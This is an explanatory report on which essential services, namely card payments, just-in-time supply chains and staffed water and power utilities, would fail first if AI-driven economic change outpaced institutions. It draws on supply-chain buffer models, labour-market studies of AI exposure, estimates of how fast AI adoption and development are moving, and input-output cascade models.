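# Which Infrastructure Fails First When Automation Outpaces Institutions

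## What it means for infrastructure to fail first

Infrastructure means the systems that supply people with electricity, water, food, fuel and a way to pay for them. The organisations that run and regulate these systems change slowly. A water utility takes a long time to train an operator, a regulator consults before it rewrites a rule, and a benefit office hires within a yearly budget. Artificial intelligence (AI) can change jobs, software and the demand for electricity faster than that. The question is which essential service would stop first if AI changed the economy faster than employers, regulators, utilities and benefit offices could adjust.

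The order of failure matters because the first failure sets the deadline for a response. A city whose shops would run short in four days has four days to act, even if its waterworks could run for longer. An early failure can also stop other systems that depend on the one that failed. Water pumps, card terminals and refrigerated warehouses all need electricity, so a long power cut may stop them well before their own stocks or staff run out. A failure that spreads this way, because one system's output is another's input, is called a cascade. The engineering paper *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis as cases where trouble in one system affected others, directly and indirectly.

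Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that operators of US infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. They point out that power grids, transport and communications increasingly use AI, which itself needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore disable some of the software that engineers would use to restore power.

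### Dependencies, buffers and time

An infrastructure dependency is an input that an essential service cannot run without, such as power, staff, data links or chemicals. A café, for example, depends on milk and keeps a two-day supply in its fridge. That supply is a buffer, a term that also covers spare capacity, trained reserve staff and fallback methods, such as serving black coffee. If the dairy closes, the café can serve as usual for two days, which is its time to survive. If the owner needs five days to find another dairy, the time to recover is five days, and customers go without milk for three. A bigger fridge or a standing arrangement with a second dairy would shorten that gap.

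*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) applied the same two measures to Ford. In the paper, time to recover is how long a supplier's site or process needs to return to full function after a disruption. Time to survive is the longest the whole system can run without loss of performance while that site is down. The model removed one site at a time, assumed Ford would respond as well as it could by moving stock, switching suppliers or idling plants, and counted the lost vehicles. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 would have had no impact and 408 would have had a very high impact. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week.

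Some of Ford's largest exposures were to parts it spent little on, so a part's price and prestige were poor guides to whether losing it would stop the line. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also warned that suppliers may underestimate how long they would need to recover. Ford could use time to survive to decide which suppliers' estimates to check, because an error would matter little where time to survive far exceeded the stated recovery time.

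Institutional adjustment is the slower process by which organisations change their rules, staffing, training, contracts and budgets to adapt to new conditions. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, splits the delay into three intervals. Observational lag is the time before the effects of a new technology become reliably visible. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a binding rule or a funded programme. A ministerial statement or an early consultation does not count as a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time before support reaches the workers or regions that need it. Liu writes about robots and other AI-driven machines, but the intervals apply more widely. Liu presents them as a version of the older "pacing problem", in which law and institutions trail behind technology.

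The speed of automation matters even if the final amount stays the same. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models workers whose jobs disappear as joining a queue for retraining. While the queue is short, they complete retraining at a normal pace. As it grows, the number who finish each year approaches a ceiling because instructors, places and credentials are scarce, so each person waits longer. Retrained workers also enter their new occupations at around the same time, which temporarily lowers wages there. The longer wait and lower wages make staying in the queue less worthwhile, and some people leave the labour force, for instance for disability insurance or retirement.

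Levy Yeyati compares two transitions with the same end point, one taking 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of eventual adoption and the other 4.4 years. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force long term is 8 per cent in the slower transition and 26 per cent in the faster one. The 8 per cent is a benchmark from data on displaced workers, but the 26 per cent is calculated by assuming that at most about 2.6 per cent of the workforce can be retrained each year, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figure. The model does not cover utilities, but a utility that has to replace licensed operators relies on a training system with the same kind of limit, and governments cannot add instructors quickly.

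### Three meanings of "first"

"First" can refer to time, likelihood or harm, and the answers may differ.

A card terminal that loses its data link may refuse ordinary payments within seconds, but most shoppers lose very little if the link comes back in an hour. A waterworks might run for weeks with too few staff, then cause much more harm once water treatment worsened. "Failing first" could therefore mean failing soonest, as payments do here, or causing the most harm, as water does. Which failure is more likely to happen is a separate question.

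Failing first in time is the easiest of the three senses to study because it does not require knowing how likely a disruption is. Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimated how each loss would affect Ford before considering its probability, because managers can seldom estimate the chance of a rare event accurately. That chance is even harder to estimate for a rapid AI transition, which has no track record. But the order of failure depends on which input is lost. Losing power would produce a different sequence from losing staff, so a rough ranking has to compare time to survive with time to recover separately for each loss.

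In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain that harm depends on which functions are affected, how long the disruption lasts and what alternatives are available. They add that even a widespread infrastructure failure would not by itself amount to extinction or permanent collapse. To claim that it would, one would need a separate argument for why people could not recover.

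### Supply, payments and staffed utilities

Just-in-time supply means holding little stock and relying on frequent deliveries timed to need. Toyota, the carmaker that developed the method, describes a chain in which each stage keeps only the minimum number of parts. When the next stage collects some, the previous stage makes replacements in time for the next collection. A car has more than 30,000 parts, many of them from other companies, and it can't be completed if even one is missing. The method saves money because idle stock is expensive, but it also removes buffers by design.

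Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, measured both sides of that trade-off among publicly traded manufacturers between 1971 and 2019. After firms adopted just-in-time, their inventories fell by about 13 per cent relative to sales, and their sales rose by about 9 per cent. But their sales were also 30 to 50 per cent more sensitive than other firms' to growth in order backlogs across the economy. Ortiz does not attribute the gains entirely to just-in-time, because better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt it. In Ortiz's model of the whole economy, lean inventories raised profits by 8.8 per cent in normal times compared with the inventory habits of the 1970s and 1980s, but more than doubled the fall in output after a supply shock on the scale of early 2020. The data come from manufacturers, but a hospital or waterworks that relies on frequent small deliveries has the same exposure.

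Payments depend more on messages than on stock. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand divides an electronic payment into five steps. The shopper presents a card at a terminal, the terminal passes on an instruction to pay, and the shopper's bank authorises the payment after checking that there is money in the account. Clearing then works out what banks owe each other, and settlement moves the money. *How payments work*, a guide from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, explains that a clearing organisation usually bundles many payments at fixed times and sends the totals for settlement between the banks' accounts at the central bank. The central bank hosts settlement because it cannot run out of money or go bankrupt. Ordinary transfers may not arrive until the next day, while instant payments settle within seconds at any hour.

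Shoppers would therefore notice a broken link at the till immediately, but might not notice a fault in settlement for hours. Sweden has recently added a buffer against the broken link. Under an agreement described in the Riksbank's *Offline payments*, most adult cardholders have been able to buy food, medicines and fuel in shops during data failures of up to seven days since July 2026. They do so with offline payments, which are electronic payments that a shop can accept without a live network connection. The customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, the chip approves the purchase up to a certain amount, and the terminal, which still needs electricity, stores the record until the connection returns.

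Some utilities lose service in yet another way, when they lack skilled staff on site. Grid control rooms need people to watch the network and decide what to disconnect when supply falls short. Line crews must travel to a broken cable. Water treatment involves both desk work and physical work. O*NET's *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*, an entry in a US database of occupations, lists collecting and testing samples and adjusting equipment controls among the core tasks. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, these plants run around the clock with rotating shifts, and operators may be on call for emergencies. Operators usually need a state licence and long on-the-job training, so a plant that loses them cannot replace them quickly.

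AI can take over part of this work, but Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty perform poorly in cascading failures and in crises that go beyond the assumptions of their training. They propose limits on what such systems may do alone, with closer human oversight where the stakes are higher. Some utilities also keep a manual fallback, so that staff can run the service by hand when its automated controls are unavailable. This works only if the utility still employs people with the right skills.

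### Five routes from fast change to failure

Infrastructure can lose its staff when people leave for other work, go on strike, or lose their jobs because an employer expects AI to replace them. A strike can empty a control room overnight. The effects of dismissals and resignations may not show for months, because the remaining staff can cover ordinary shifts, but there may then be too few people to handle a storm. Pendleton and colleagues make the related point that as AI displaces labour, fewer people remain who could step in or reverse a decision.

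**A jump in demand** can use up a service's buffer even when every supplier and employee is still in place. A café with two days' worth of milk runs out in one if twice as many customers come. New data centres can draw more power than a local grid has spare. Households that expect shortages may stock up, and a wave of job losses would send many people to the benefit office in the same month.

Organisations can change software faster than they can test how it will behave in use. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, published in December 2026, James Lindsay describes a run of outages the month before at companies including Microsoft, United and Delta airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Officials said that neither hostile governments nor criminals were responsible. In many cases, the apparent cause was organisations' own work to patch flaws that AI had found. Slower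 patching is not an obvious remedy, because leaving the flaws in place would also have been risky.

**Reliance on one supplier.** If many banks, grocers and utilities use the same cloud company or AI model, one fault can stop them all at once. Pendleton and colleagues trace this worry to the concentration of data and systems in a handful of cloud firms. When systems that share a component, supplier or design fail simultaneously, this is called a common-mode failure. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from a cascade, in which one system brings down another, and note that simultaneous failures do not prove a cascade. The two also need different remedies, since a backup generator protects a water works when the grid fails but does nothing about a fault in control software that every neighbouring works also uses.

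**Lost incomes.** People without wages fall behind on their bills and pay less tax. Utilities then have less to spend on maintenance and crews, and governments have less for benefits just as claims rise. This is probably the slowest route, since bills and taxes fall due at intervals and most institutions can borrow for a while. But *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that institutional damage may already be deep by the time displacement becomes visible in tax receipts or the demand for social services, though it does not measure the delay. Liu gives the example of Germany, where unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932, while the state faced tight budgets and political conflict. Liu counts slow institutions as only one cause of what followed.

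The routes can also combine. A utility short of revenue might lay off operators and buy the same control software as its neighbours, which would leave it with fewer people to run the plant by hand if that software failed.

### Evidence from partial analogues

No one has observed an economy in which AI outpaced institutions across all these systems at once, so the evidence comes from partial analogues. Labour-market data show how fast AI is spreading and whose work it replaces, but seldom whether a service suffered. Models simulate how a shortage would spread under assumptions their builders choose. Pandemic records cover sudden staff absences combined with sudden surges in demand. Strikes show the effects of losing labour alone, while grid failures and payment outages show what stops when a technical input is lost. Experiments on operators test whether people can still take over from automation.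 The incidents of 2026 most closely reflect the present pace of software change, though most were short.

Such analogues are useful because the impact of a disruption often depends on how long it lasts rather than what caused it, as Simchi-Levi and colleagues observed at Ford. A warehouse without drivers for a week has much the same problem whether they are ill, on strike or dismissed. The comparison is weaker for recovery. Strikers usually return to their jobs and sick workers get better, but a dismissed operator may have moved away or let a licence lapse, and the employer may no longer have anyone who can train a successor.

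## How fast AI is spreading and where it replaces labour

Employment records from the United States, France and Canada showed no wave of AI layoffs by mid-2026, which suggests that AI was not yet eliminating jobs faster than institutions could respond. In two of the three countries, though, employers were hiring fewer young people for the occupations where AI can do the most.

### Fewer young recruits, but few layoffs

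The US figures come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how far language models could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks.

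Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment starts at 100 in both, it ends at 89 in the most exposed groups and 110 in the others, a shortfall of 19 per cent. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it is still growing. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent.

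Reduced hiring explains most of the gap. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. When they compared only the most and least exposed groups, young workers' employment differed by about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to about 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work left 8, which could be due to chance. Graduates may have been having a bad few years for other reasons, or AI may mostly affect jobs that need a degree, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect they were trying to measure. The most direct evidence for AI's role is that losses were greatest where people used the AI model Claude to automate tasks, while employment held steady or rose where people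 mainly used it to help with their work.

The French results are similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among 21- to 29-year-olds. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was not clearly different from employment at other firms.

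Statistics Canada economists used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 to compare hiring in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the latest six. The hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in occupations with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in those where AI was more likely to replace people, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). In coding-intensive jobs, the rate fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. It had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, one of the economists, suggested that firms may have hired too many people then.

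The Canadian age band, 15 to 29, may hide part of an effect. In the US data the gap was much smaller among 26- to 30-year-olds, so the Canadian band mixes the most affected workers with many others. But the French researchers also used a wide band and still found a fall, so the band can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't explain why Canadian hiring fell most where exposure was low. Mehdi mentioned US tariffs and changes in immigration, either of which could have outweighed a small effect of AI.

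For an essential service, a fall in hiring is even harder to notice than layoffs, because the staff shortage appears only as people retire or move on. By then the employer may have lost several years when it could have trained replacements.

### How far firms have adopted AI

Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, carried out between late February and early April 2026. Of French firms with at least 20 employees, 67 per cent used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The share was 64 per cent among the smallest firms in the survey and 83 per cent among those with 1,000 or more staff. But only 31 per cent of users had seen any gain in productivity, and 38 per cent of firms named a lack of uses for AI as the main obstacle to using it more.

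The French Treasury (DG Trésor) was more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). It called adoption by firms "modest" and said that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. The two accounts are compatible because the survey counts a firm as a user even if it is only experimenting. The survey also leaves out banks and shops, which are central to payments and food supply.

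Genre and Parpais found that firms used AI mainly in support functions. The firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderate fall in employment over the next three years. Most of the job losses they foresee are therefore still to come and would not appear in hiring figures up to mid-2026.

### Faster models and slower workplaces

AI models are improving faster than workplaces are changing. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps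 80 per cent of the acceleration.

That factor of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

Even if the estimate is right, it describes how quickly Anthropic improves its models at tasks with clear answers. A water company has much more to do before it can use such a model. Suppose it needs two years to bring in new control software: three months to choose a product, and the rest to connect it to old equipment, test it, retrain staff and satisfy the regulator. If the next model comes out in six months instead of twelve, the company can start sooner, but it still needs the two years. It may even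 start again if the product goes out of date during testing.

Adoption is faster where nobody has to approve it. An office worker can open a chatbot today, and a software supplier can add AI features to a program that thousands of firms already use. Organisations may also have to react to AI they never adopted, for instance by patching flaws it has found in their software.

### Which infrastructure jobs would change first

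Office work tops most exposure rankings. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a ranking by economists from the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France, in which accounting, administrative and secretarial staff came first among the roughly 4.5 million most exposed employees in France. Call centres and software teams are also exposed. US payroll data show that employment of the youngest workers in those occupations fell while employment of older workers held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University.

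The workers who physically keep water and power running are among the least exposed to AI. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to the tasks of US occupations. Customer service representatives scored among the highest and water treatment operators among the lowest. Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings Brynjolfsson and colleagues used as their main measure, found no exposed tasks among workers who install and repair power lines.

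Those ratings are older than the models of 2026. They also cover only language models, so they are a poor guide to lorry drivers, who would be replaced by self-driving vehicles. They may also understate how much control-room work software could do. Grid controllers spend much of their shift reading screens, comparing forecasts and writing logs, and software can do a lot of that. It can't easily take over responsibility for cutting off a district when supply runs short, or replace the judgement of someone who has seen the network behave oddly before.

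As a rough guide, the easier a job is to do from home, the easier it is to automate. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in French office jobs to how easily people can do those jobs from home. In the US data, however, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers barely narrowed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for working from home, so remote work is probably not the main reason for the gap. The guide is still useful for distinguishing a utility's billing department, which is more exposed to automation, from its repair crews.

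Together, these points suggest that billing, customer service, payroll, purchasing, and software development and maintenance would change first in all three systems. Planning work would follow, such as scheduling deliveries, forecasting electricity demand and setting warehouse stock levels. Control rooms would change later, and field crews last. Driving is hard to place in this order because automating it depends on a different technology and on whether each country's law allows it.

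Payments have the largest share of work that automation changes early, because banks and card networks consist mostly of software and offices. Just-in-time supply chains have plenty of such work in planning and ordering, but their lorries and warehouses still need people on site. Waterworks have relatively little. Job losses would not necessarily make payments fail first. A bank can automate its call centre without interrupting card payments, and only customers' waiting times for an answer would change.

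The greater danger for payments is probably in software teams. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, and complements knowledge they gain through practice. Engineers who have kept an old settlement system running through several failures have a lot of this practical knowledge. If banks stop hiring the juniors who would have learned it from these engineers, the banks may save money for years and then find that nobody knows how to restart the system.

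Office automation could help utilities recruit. A billing clerk who loses their job might apply to train as an operator, though the limit on retraining that Levy Yeyati modelled would still apply.

### Will adoption take years or decades?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, expects very little time before full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without needing people. He argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's findings show AI is already speeding up its own development, and that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. A simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. If the extrapolation held, AI might also take on the work that now slows adoption, such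 as connecting old databases, writing tests and training staff. Earlier technologies would then be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads, because none of them could help to install itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will bring change slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy, and they argue that products spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Their best historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because operators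 there are cautious and regulators require them to be.

Most of that argument still holds despite the acceleration METR measured, because it never depended on models improving slowly. The French survey also supports it. Two-thirds of firms used AI, but fewer than a third of those had become more productive. It is harder to judge why organisations are slow. Firms that can't think of a use for AI may find one as soon as a better model suggests it, but a rule requiring a human operator on every shift will stay in force until someone changes it, however good the model is.

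Both sides could be right about different parts of the same utility. Its billing office might change within a year, while its treatment plant took ten. Managers would then be cutting the office budget while trying to find money for plant operators. Quick change in the office could weaken the plant even if software never controlled the pumps.

### How long institutions take to adjust

Licensing is slow partly because it requires experience. US states commonly require an exam and about a year of work at a plant for an entry-level licence in water treatment. An operator usually needs several more years to run a large or complex plant. Apprenticeships for power-line workers often last three or four years. A utility can raise wages to attract licensed workers, but then another utility loses them.

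Rules can take longer still. In March 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to regulate two PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water. It proposed limits in March 2023 and issued the final rule in April 2024, three years after the decision. Water systems had until 2029 to comply, and in 2025 the agency announced plans to extend the deadline for those two chemicals to 2031. This was a hard case, with expensive equipment to buy and considerable opposition, and an agency can act faster in an emergency. But if AI developers kept up the doubled pace that METR estimated, they would make about as much progress in those three years as in six years at the earlier rate.

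New power projects also have to queue for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024 edition) found that the typical US project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, up from less than two years for projects completed in 2008.

These processes also make hiring cuts slow to reverse. A water utility that stopped taking trainees in 2026 and resumed in 2028 would get its first newly licensed operators in about 2029, and none of them could take charge of a large plant until the early 2030s.

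## Models of how shortages spread

A utility that needs years to train new operators is in trouble only if its remaining staff can't keep the plant running that long. In the terms Simchi-Levi and colleagues applied to Ford, its time to recover would then exceed its time to survive. Comparing these times can also show which of several linked services would stop first, if we know what each service depends on and how long it can last without each input.

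### Cheap parts with expensive consequences

Suppose a carmaker sells 100 cars a day, has 300 finished cars in stock and loses one of its plants for 14 days. Its other plants can make 60 cars a day, so it takes the missing 40 from stock. The stock lasts seven and a half days, which is the time to survive. For the remaining six and a half days the company loses 40 sales a day, or 260 in all. The Ford model did a similar calculation for thousands of sites. When there were too few parts for every vehicle, it also calculated which ones to build to minimize the loss.

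Ford was badly exposed to the loss of some cheap parts, including a sensor that its buyers had paid little attention to because they spent so little on it. Simchi-Levi and colleagues identified about 1,500 more sites that deserved attention. A two-week stoppage at one of the sites that Ford newly classed as high-impact would have cost it between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue. Ford was also monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would have had little effect.

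An article in the trade publication SupplyChainBrain gives two more examples, valves that cost a few dollars and O-rings that cost a few cents. In it, Simchi-Levi explained that companies often have other suppliers and plenty of stock for expensive parts, but not for small ones.

Ford is less able to protect itself against shortages of cheap parts partly because it has less bargaining power with their suppliers. It can press a seat maker to keep a second factory because it spends so much with that company. It has little influence over a company that sells it a cheap sensor, and there may be only a few such companies to choose from. Ford could stock more sensors, but its policy is to keep inventories lean. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest redesigning products around standard components, so that Ford would buy more from each supplier and could ask for more in return. A waterworks may have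 a similar problem with a treatment chemical or specialist technician that takes up little of its budget but is essential.

Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has used the two measures to decide where to hold more stock. Annette Clayton, who heads its North American business, told MIT News that the company added stock where long shipping times had made time to recover longer than time to survive.

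The model's results are probably optimistic because it assumes that Ford would respond as well as possible. A real company may take days to work out what has happened. It may also find that its competitors have already called the same backup supplier. Simchi-Levi and colleagues say an extended version of the model could include this second problem.

### The order in which linked services stop

Ford wanted to know how each disruption would affect one company. For a city, the question is how a disruption passes between services, and that requires a time for each of them:

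`T_i = the smaller of D_i and the lowest value of (T_j + b_ij) among i's essential inputs j`

T_i is the time at which service i stops, and D_i is when it would stop because of a direct disruption, such as a storm or a walkout. T_j is the time at which input j stops, and the buffer b_ij is how long service i can run without that input. If input j comes back before the buffer runs out, service i keeps going.

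The calculation of the order in which services stop starts with the first one to stop. It adds the buffer of each service that depends on it to the time it stopped, then moves on to whichever service stops next. This is the same method as finding the shortest route on a map, with buffers instead of distances. When a service stops depends only on the chain leading to it with the shortest total buffer, so lengthening a buffer elsewhere doesn't delay it.

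This example uses invented numbers for four services. A storm cuts off the electricity for a week, starting at hour 0. Card payment systems have batteries that last 8 hours. Delivery companies have depot generators that can run for 48 hours, but the companies will work for only 24 hours without payment. The waterworks has enough diesel for 72 hours and enough treatment chemicals for 120 hours without a delivery.

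| Service | Essential inputs and buffers | Stops at hour | Stops at hour if card payments have 60 hours of battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | None in this example | 0 | 0 |
| Card payments | Electricity, 8 hours | 8 | 60 |
| Deliveries | Electricity, 48 hours; card payments, 24 hours | 32 | 48 |
| Water | Electricity, 72 hours; deliveries, 120 hours | 72 | 72 |

Card payments stop at hour 8. The depots' generators would last until hour 48, but the delivery companies stop delivering at hour 32, after 24 hours without card payments. The waterworks runs out of diesel at hour 72, though its chemicals would last until hour 152.

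If card payments had 60 hours of battery, deliveries would last 16 hours longer, at no expense to the delivery companies, and would stop before payments did. The water supply would last no longer, because diesel was its limit. The extra battery would matter even more in a shorter power cut. If electricity came back at hour 40, the larger battery would have kept card payments and deliveries running throughout, whereas both would have stopped under the original buffers.

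A service can also stop after engineers have fixed the original fault. Suppose, with the original buffers, that power returns at hour 20 but card payments need another 15 hours to restart. Card payments are then out from hour 8 to hour 35, three hours longer than the delivery companies will wait. Deliveries stop at hour 32, twelve hours after power returns.

Now suppose the power stays on, but a walkout leaves the waterworks unable to run safely after 10 hours. In the model, water stops at hour 10 and nothing else stops. In a real city, some power stations and data centres need water for cooling, so they might stop too.

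Estimating how long each buffer will last is harder than the arithmetic. A waterworks may know how much diesel it has without knowing that the depots expect a refill from the same tanker company. In that case the two buffers are not independent, and both will be shorter than planned. Most services also get worse before they stop, but the formula treats them as either running or not.

### Why spending is a poor guide to dependence

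Economists often trace dependencies through what industries buy from each other. The standard method is the input-output model of the economist Wassily Leontief:

`x = Ax + f`

Here x is the output of each industry and f is what households and other final customers buy. The table A lists how much each industry needs from every other industry to produce one dollar of output, so Ax is the output that industries use up among themselves. Solving for x gives `x = (I − A)⁻¹ f`, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

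In a hypothetical economy with only electricity and water, each dollar's worth of water takes 20 cents' worth of electricity to produce, and each dollar's worth of electricity takes 10 cents' worth of water. If households buy $90 of electricity and $40 of water, the two industries have to produce $100 of electricity and $50 of water. If households then buy $10 less water, water output falls by $10.20, because the power company also needs slightly less of it, and electricity output falls by $2.04.

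In this form, the model follows a loss of demand back to suppliers. The inoperability model of Yacov Haimes, Joost Santos and their colleagues uses the same proportions but measures each industry's loss as a share of its normal output:

`q = A*q + c*`

An industry's inoperability, q, ranges from 0, when the industry works normally, to 1, when it has stopped completely. The initial disturbance is c*, and A* is the table A converted into shares. In the two-industry example, households' lower spending on water is a disturbance of 0.2, or 20 per cent of normal water output. The resulting inoperability is about 0.204 for water and 0.020 for electricity, which are the same losses as before in different units.

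Anderson, Santos and Haimes applied this approach to the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2025) reports that they used records from each state to set inoperability at 26, 20 and 7 per cent on three successive days. They estimated a loss of up to $6.53 billion, of which about a third came directly from the electricity supply. Because the timing came from the records, the calculation could show how much a blackout cost but not which service it would stop first.

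The fixed proportions in these models can make a loss look too small. Suppose the power company in the two-industry example loses 30 per cent of its capacity. Economists often trace the effect on its customers with a related model named after Ambica Ghosh. Electricity is worth a fifth of what the water company produces, so in this model water output falls by about 6 per cent. But the water company's pumps need all of their electricity, and might stop completely unless there was a generator on site. Ford's sensor was easy to overlook for the same reason.

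Assuming fixed proportions can also overstate a loss. In the strictest version of the Leontief approach, an industry needs every input in the usual amount, and running out of any of them stops production. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of steelmakers, which buy from restaurants because they run canteens and entertain clients. In this version, closing restaurants would dramatically cut steel production.

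Sprintson and Oughton measured how much these choices matter. They applied three models to three American power cuts, including the Texas blackouts of February 2021. Based on the electricity that customers did not receive, they put the initial loss in Texas at $192 million. They then estimated the further losses to the US economy:

- $130 million with the inoperability model, which covered only effects on suppliers
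- $340 million with the Leontief and Ghosh models combined, which covered both suppliers and customers
- $16.8 billion with a "critical input" model, in which losing a given percentage of electricity cuts every industry's output by that same percentage.

The largest of the three estimates is about 130 times the smallest, though all three start from the same blackout and the same initial loss. How Sprintson and Oughton measured that loss had a smaller effect. When they counted households without power instead of missing electricity, the inoperability estimate fell to $45 million. They also measured the loss a third way, using satellite images of night-time light.

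Other estimates vary too widely to show which model is most accurate. One earlier study put the indirect cost of the Texas blackouts at $664 million, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's figure was as high as $27.2 billion. Sprintson and Oughton advise treating results from such models as upper limits, because the models leave out backup generators, rerouting and recovery. That advice makes sense for the critical-input model but is harder to accept for the inoperability model, whose estimates were well below all the others.

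They put more trust in the models' results on which industries were hit worst. Finance and business services had the largest losses in both the critical-input model and the combined one. Education and health came second in one model, and mining in the other. Finance is a very large industry, so a large loss in dollars does not mean that it stopped early, or at all.

### A model with stocks and a calendar

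A model can show the order in which shortages occur only if it includes dates, stocks and a way to separate an industry's essential inputs from the rest. In the spring of 2020, Pichler and colleagues built a model with all three to forecast the effects of the UK's first Covid-19 lockdown.

The model divides the economy into 55 industries and moves forward one day at a time. Each day, an industry produces the smallest of three amounts: what its workers can make, what its stocks of inputs allow, and what its customers have ordered. If it can't fill every order, each customer gets the same fraction of what it asked for. The industry then orders more inputs to bring its stocks back to their usual level. It also hires or lays off workers gradually, and hiring takes twice as long as laying off.

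Pichler and colleagues asked the research firm IHS Markit to survey its industry analysts on whether an industry could keep producing if a particular input was unavailable for two months. The final version of the study, *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022), reports that the analysts rated 477 inputs as critical, 365 as important and 2,388 as not critical. In that version, an industry stops producing if it runs out of a critical input, drops to half its output if it runs out of an important one, and carries on as before if it runs out of any other.

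An input is critical here if an industry can't operate without it for two months. Electricity and gas were critical for 60 per cent of industries. Some manufacturers had 15 critical inputs, while water supply had only four. The analysts often rated finance as important but not critical. That rating covers financial services in general, but a shop that couldn't take card payments would probably have problems well before two months had passed.

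### How the forecast did

In May 2020, before anyone knew the outcome, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020) predicted that UK gross domestic product (GDP) would be 21.5 per cent lower in the second quarter of 2020 than in the last quarter of 2019. The Office for National Statistics later estimated the fall at 22.1 per cent. The Bank of England had forecast about 30 per cent. The median forecast from banks and other institutions was roughly 18 per cent, converted from a 16.6 per cent fall between the first and second quarters.

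This forecast is better evidence than a model fitted to events afterwards, though some of its accuracy was luck. Pichler and colleagues couldn't get the UK's list of essential industries in time, so they used Italy's, which was stricter. Many British firms closed voluntarily, so the Italian list described what happened in Britain better than the British rules did.

Pichler and colleagues later tested 30 combinations of lockdown severity and assumptions about inputs. With every input treated as critical, the two most severe lockdowns cut modelled output by about 50 per cent. Several other combinations came close to the real fall, but a close match doesn't prove that the model had the right dependencies, because a milder lockdown with stricter input needs can give much the same total as a harsher one with looser needs.

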